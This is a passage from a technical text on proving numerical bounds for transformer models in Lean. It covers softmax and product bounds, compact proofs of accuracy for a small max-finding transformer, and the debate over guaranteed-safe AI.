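When a new block raises the maximum from m to m′, the algorithm multiplies both sums by exp(m − m′) before adding the new terms. For the two positions above, it starts with m = 0, S = 1 and T = 2. The second position raises m to ln 3, so the old sums shrink to 1/3 and 2/3. Adding the new terms gives S = 4/3 and T = 20/3, so T/S is 5, as before. A proof by induction would show that S and T match their definitions after every block.

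The current library has a theorem that bounds the rounding error in this running softmax, described in the section on floating point. According to George and colleagues, the theorem takes the scores and values as inputs, so rounding in the dot products that produce the scores needs a separate bound. Neither result covers the GPU code.

### Bounds that need no input range

Some numerical bounds take little work to prove. An attention head's output is a weighted average of its values, so if every value lies between −2 and 3, the output does too, whatever the attention scores are.

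Most transformers also normalise each position's list before an attention or MLP layer. In a common version, the layer subtracts the mean and rescales the list so that its squares average at most 1. With 4,096 numbers, the squares then add up to at most 4,096, so no number can exceed 64 in size. This holds for every input, and it stops bounds from growing without limit as they pass from block to block. (A learned scale usually follows, which changes the limit by a known factor.)

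Such bounds are usually far too loose to show that a model's answer stays the same. A tighter bound must account for how the scores and weights change with the input, which is harder for attention than for the networks in earlier sections.

### Products of two varying quantities

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, whereas an attention score is a sum of products of query and key entries, both of which depend on the input. The head then multiplies the attention weights by the values, and these also both depend on the input.

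The standard linear bounds for a product are due to Garth McCormick, who published them in 1976. Let x lie between a and A, and y between b and B. Then x − a and y − b are both non-negative, so their product is too. Expanding (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0 gives the first line below, and the other three come from the same argument with other pairs of limits:

```
xy ≥ a·y + b·x − a·b
xy ≥ A·y + B·x − A·B
xy ≤ A·y + b·x − A·b
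xy ≤ a·y + B·x − a·B
```

Lean can prove each one in a line:

```lean
theorem mul_lower {x y a b : ℝ} (hx : a ≤ x) (hy : b ≤ y) :
    a * y + b * x - a * b ≤ x * y := by
  nlinarith [mul_nonneg (sub_nonneg.mpr hx) (sub_nonneg.mpr hy)]
```

Suppose x is in [1, 3] and y is in [2, 4]. At x = 2 and y = 3, the product is 6. Both lower bounds give 5 and both upper bounds give 7, while interval arithmetic gives the range 2 to 12.

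The error is largest at the midpoint, where it is (A − a)(B − b)/4, so it grows in proportion to the area of the region. In a head with d = 64, if every entry of the query and key can vary by 0.1 in either direction, each product can be off by 0.01 and the score by 64 × 0.01 / 8 = 0.08. If every entry can vary by 1, each product can be off by 1 and the score by 8. Softmax exponentiates the scores, and e^8 is about 3,000, so we could conclude almost nothing from the bound about which position gets the most weight.

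### Softmax

Softmax divides an exponential by a sum that includes that exponential, but interval arithmetic treats the numerator and denominator as independent. With two scores between 0 and 1, the numerator lies in [1, 2.72] and the denominator in [2, 5.44], so dividing the intervals gives an upper bound of 1.36 on each weight, although no weight can exceed 1.

Dividing through by the numerator removes the problem. For two scores, let t = s₂ − s₁. Then

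w₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(t))

and t lies in [−1, 1], so w₁ lies between 0.269 and 0.731. These limits are exact.

They are still constants, and a verifier needs bounds that follow the input. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, derive several. One replaces each exponential by the straight line that joins its endpoints, which lies above the curve. On [−1, 1] the line is 1.543 + 1.175·t, which gives

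w₁ ≥ 1 / (2.543 + 1.175·t)

The bound is exact at t = −1 and t = 1. At t = 0 it gives 0.393, while the true weight is 0.5 and the constant bound is 0.269. The right-hand side is a convex function of t, so any tangent to it is a linear lower bound that a CROWN-style method can use.

### Results on transformers

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) extended CROWN's linear bounds to attention and verified sentiment classifiers with up to three layers, letting the vectors for one or two words in a sentence change. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) used a different family of shapes and certified regions with radii 28 times larger on average than earlier methods could. They also certified sentences in which every word could change to any of its synonyms.

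These models and the vision transformers in the 2026 competition are far smaller than current language models. The results also come from ordinary verification programs and have not been proved in Lean.

TorchLean's graph format includes softmax and attention, but George and colleagues claim to have proved bounds for only a selected set of operators. Their rounding theorem for a transformer block assumes bounds on the exact values, so it leaves open the hard part of the problem, which is proving those bounds.

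### A transformer that finds the largest number

The bounds so far treat a head as a formula and use no knowledge of what it learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use that knowledge in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out, from a network's weights, what algorithm it runs. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof of the model's performance.

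Their transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on fewer than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The copies' average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92%.

The theorem they want is a lower bound on accuracy over every possible input:

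share of sequences answered correctly ≥ b

Unlike the robustness properties in earlier sections, it covers all inputs at once and allows some failures.

The models all work in much the same way. The head gives larger numbers higher attention scores: each increase of 1 in a number adds about 1.24 to its score, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to, so giving weight to the number 50 raises the output score for "50". A *direct path* through the residual stream also carries the last number to the output, but its effect is small.

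A difficult sequence is 49, 50, 49, 49. Each 49 gets about 0.29 times the weight of the 50, so the three 49s together get 47% of the weight and the 50 gets 53%. With the average figures for these models, the output score for 50 is only about 1.5 higher than the score for 49, while the direct path's entries are around 2.5 in size. A proof that assumes the worst case for the direct path can therefore fail on this sequence even if the model answers it correctly.

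### Long proofs and short proofs

Each proof combines a general theorem with a computation. The theorem shows that, for any weights, a program returns a number no greater than the model's accuracy. Running the program on the trained weights gives b. The theorem and computation correspond to `check_sound` and `accepted` in the section on checking bounds. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

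The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model.

Their *cubic* proof needs only sequences with at most three different numbers. To see why, fix the largest number and the last number, and call the other two a and b. A wrong answer loses if its output score minus the correct one is negative. Multiplying this difference by softmax's denominator, which is positive, turns it into a sum with one term per position. If position doesn't matter, the condition has the form

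F + f(a) + f(b) < 0.

The left side is the average of F + 2f(a) and F + 2f(b). So if the model is right when both free places hold a and when both hold b, it is also right when they hold one of each. But the real models depend slightly on position, so the proof assumes the least favourable order, which makes the bound somewhat looser.

The *sub-cubic* proofs are shorter still. They treat all numbers well below the maximum as interchangeable and assume the worst case among them, which is reasonable because the head gives them little attention. When another number is too close to the maximum, they count the model as wrong. A proof that did this whenever another number was within 4 of the maximum would lose 23% of all sequences before considering the model's weights.

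| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path | 2^21 | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder error bound | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The averaging trick helps bound a sum of two terms that depend on the same variable. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of 10y + (z − 10y), where y is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 1. The true minimum is −1. Minimising the two terms separately gives 0 + (−11) = −11, because the first uses y = 0 and the second uses y = 1. The second term's average over z is −10y. Moving this average into the first term turns the two terms into 0 and z, whose minima, 0 and −1, add up to the true minimum.

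The advantage of a structured proof grows with sequence length. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every sequence would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%.

Jason Gross and his colleagues created 102 proof strategies, and shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the explanation better. In AXRP's *40* (2025), an interview about this research, Gross presents proofs as a way to test whether interpretability works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation, by how tight a bound it gives and how little computation the proof takes.

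The 95.31% accuracy bound is limited as a safety guarantee because it allows failures on about 790,000 sequences, and an attacker would choose among those. Gross and colleagues point out that their programs bound each group of inputs separately, so one can recompute the bound for a different distribution. Recomputing it helps only if the groups that matter have good bounds.

### Small errors with no pattern

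The sub-cubic proofs replace some of the model's large tables with simpler approximations. In the table of attention scores, for example, the strongest pattern is that larger numbers score higher. It is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern, so keeping only that one introduces a very small error.

The scores come from multiplying several matrices, and simplifying each matrix before multiplying would shorten the proof. When Gross and colleagues tried this, each matrix had only a small error, but the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

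A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Multiplying by a matrix with 32 columns adds up 32 terms. If the errors in those terms have random signs, they mostly cancel, so the total is typically about √32 ≈ 5.7 times a single error. A proof that doesn't account for the signs must allow for 32 times a single error. After three multiplications, the error bound in the proof is about 180 times the typical error.

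Multiplying out the matrices always gives the actual error, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid this. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise cancels. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates that assume the errors are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. These estimates might work well in practice, but they aren't proofs, so Lean's kernel couldn't accept them.

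### Follow-ups, and the missing Lean proof

Later work applied the method to other small networks:

- Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, studied networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. Their explanation gave an accuracy bound of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful bound.
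- Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition without Black-Boxes*, turned to the MLP layer, which the first paper's model lacked. In transformers trained on modular addition, they found that the MLP approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one rectangle. This let them aim for a bound that takes time proportional to the number of weights, without testing the layer on every input.

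None of these proofs seems to have been formalized in a proof assistant. Gross and colleagues wrote the general theorems as ordinary mathematics and ran the programs in floating point. They left the difference between floating-point and real numbers to future work and did not choose a specific proof system.

The cubic proof looks like a good candidate for Lean. At the speeds guessed in earlier sections, its 34 million operations would take about half a minute in compiled code and about an hour in the kernel. Running every sequence would take 4.5 years in compiled code and 450 years in the kernel. The actual times would be higher because Lean would also have to bound the exponentials in softmax. The general theorem needs little beyond sums and inequalities, although writing out the details would take some work.

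### Why component proofs don't simply compose

In Lean, combining two component theorems takes one line:

```lean
theorem compose {f g : ℝ → ℝ} {A B C : Set ℝ}
    (hf : ∀ x ∈ A, f x ∈ B) (hg : ∀ x ∈ B, g x ∈ C) :
    ∀ x ∈ A, g (f x) ∈ C :=
  fun x hx => hg (f x) (hf x hx)
```

The difficulty is choosing the set B, which must contain every output of the first component and only inputs for which the theorem about the second holds. Suppose the theorem about an attention layer guarantees only that its outputs are at most 1.4, but the theorem about the MLP layer after it assumes inputs of at most 1. The two theorems can't be combined until someone proves a tighter bound for the attention layer or proves the MLP theorem for a larger region, where its bound will be looser.

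A theorem about a component on its own therefore needs an assumed input range. One can measure this range on sample text, but then the combined result holds only for inputs that stay within it, and nobody has proved which inputs do. The normalisation limit of 64 is always valid but usually much larger than the values that occur in practice.

Ranges also don't capture how a component's output depends on its input. Suppose a block computes x + h(x), where x is the residual stream and h(x) = −0.9x, so the block shrinks x to a tenth of its size. If we prove only that h(x) lies in [−0.9, 0.9] when x lies in [−1, 1], the sum could be as large as 1.9. After ten such blocks, the bound is about 613, although the true value is at most 10⁻¹⁰.

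A theorem that compares h with a simple formula works much better. If it states that h(x) is within 0.01 of −0.9x, each block outputs at most a tenth of its input plus 0.01, and the bound after ten blocks is about 0.011. Finding formulas like this is one way interpretability could help with larger models. However, the 0.01 is an unexplained error of the kind that ruined the shortest proofs for the four-number model, and a real block has thousands of such errors.

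Claims about what a component computes are also limited because later components can cancel its effect. A proof that one head raises the score of the correct word by 5 doesn't show that the model outputs that word, since another head might lower the score by 8. Causality avoids these problems because it involves no ranges or errors, so it holds through any number of layers.

### What to specify

The four-number model's task was also unusually easy to specify, because "output the largest number" is already a mathematical statement. People who worry about advanced AI want guarantees such as "this model never helps anyone build a weapon", and nobody knows how to write that as a formula about tokens. One could prove that a model never produces text flagged by a classifier trained to recognise dangerous text, but the proof wouldn't rule out dangerous text that the classifier misses. Whether text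 is harmful can also depend on who reads it and what they do next.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general plan for such guarantees, and Gross and colleagues cite it as a motivation for their work. The plan has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For an aircraft controller, the world model would contain the equations of flight, and the specification might be a minimum distance between aircraft. The proof can bound the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out.

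Andrew Dickson objected to hopes of this kind in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof concerns a model of the world, and the world may not behave like the model. Engineers already accept this gap for bridges and aircraft, where the physics is well understood, but Dickson argues that the threats people most fear from AI involve systems that nobody can model nearly as well. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effects on the human body. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the starting conditions. He also doubts that AI will improve formal modelling enough before the dangers arrive, and notes that a guarantee about a physical device requires people to keep inspecting it.

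Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that every guarantee depends on its assumptions, but argues that the approach states them openly, so that other people can examine and improve them, whereas testing leaves them unstated. A world model can also allow for a wide range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and a proof that covers all of them remains valid if the truth is anywhere in that range.

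This is a good reply for a controller whose surroundings engineers can describe. If the wind never exceeds 80 km/h, a proof that covers every wind speed up to that limit holds without a weather forecast. The reply is less convincing for biology or persuasion. A world model broad enough to include every way a person might react to a message would probably include some disastrous reactions to harmless messages, and the verifier could then approve almost nothing. Dickson's objection seems strongest for these open-ended cases, where the specification is also hardest to write.
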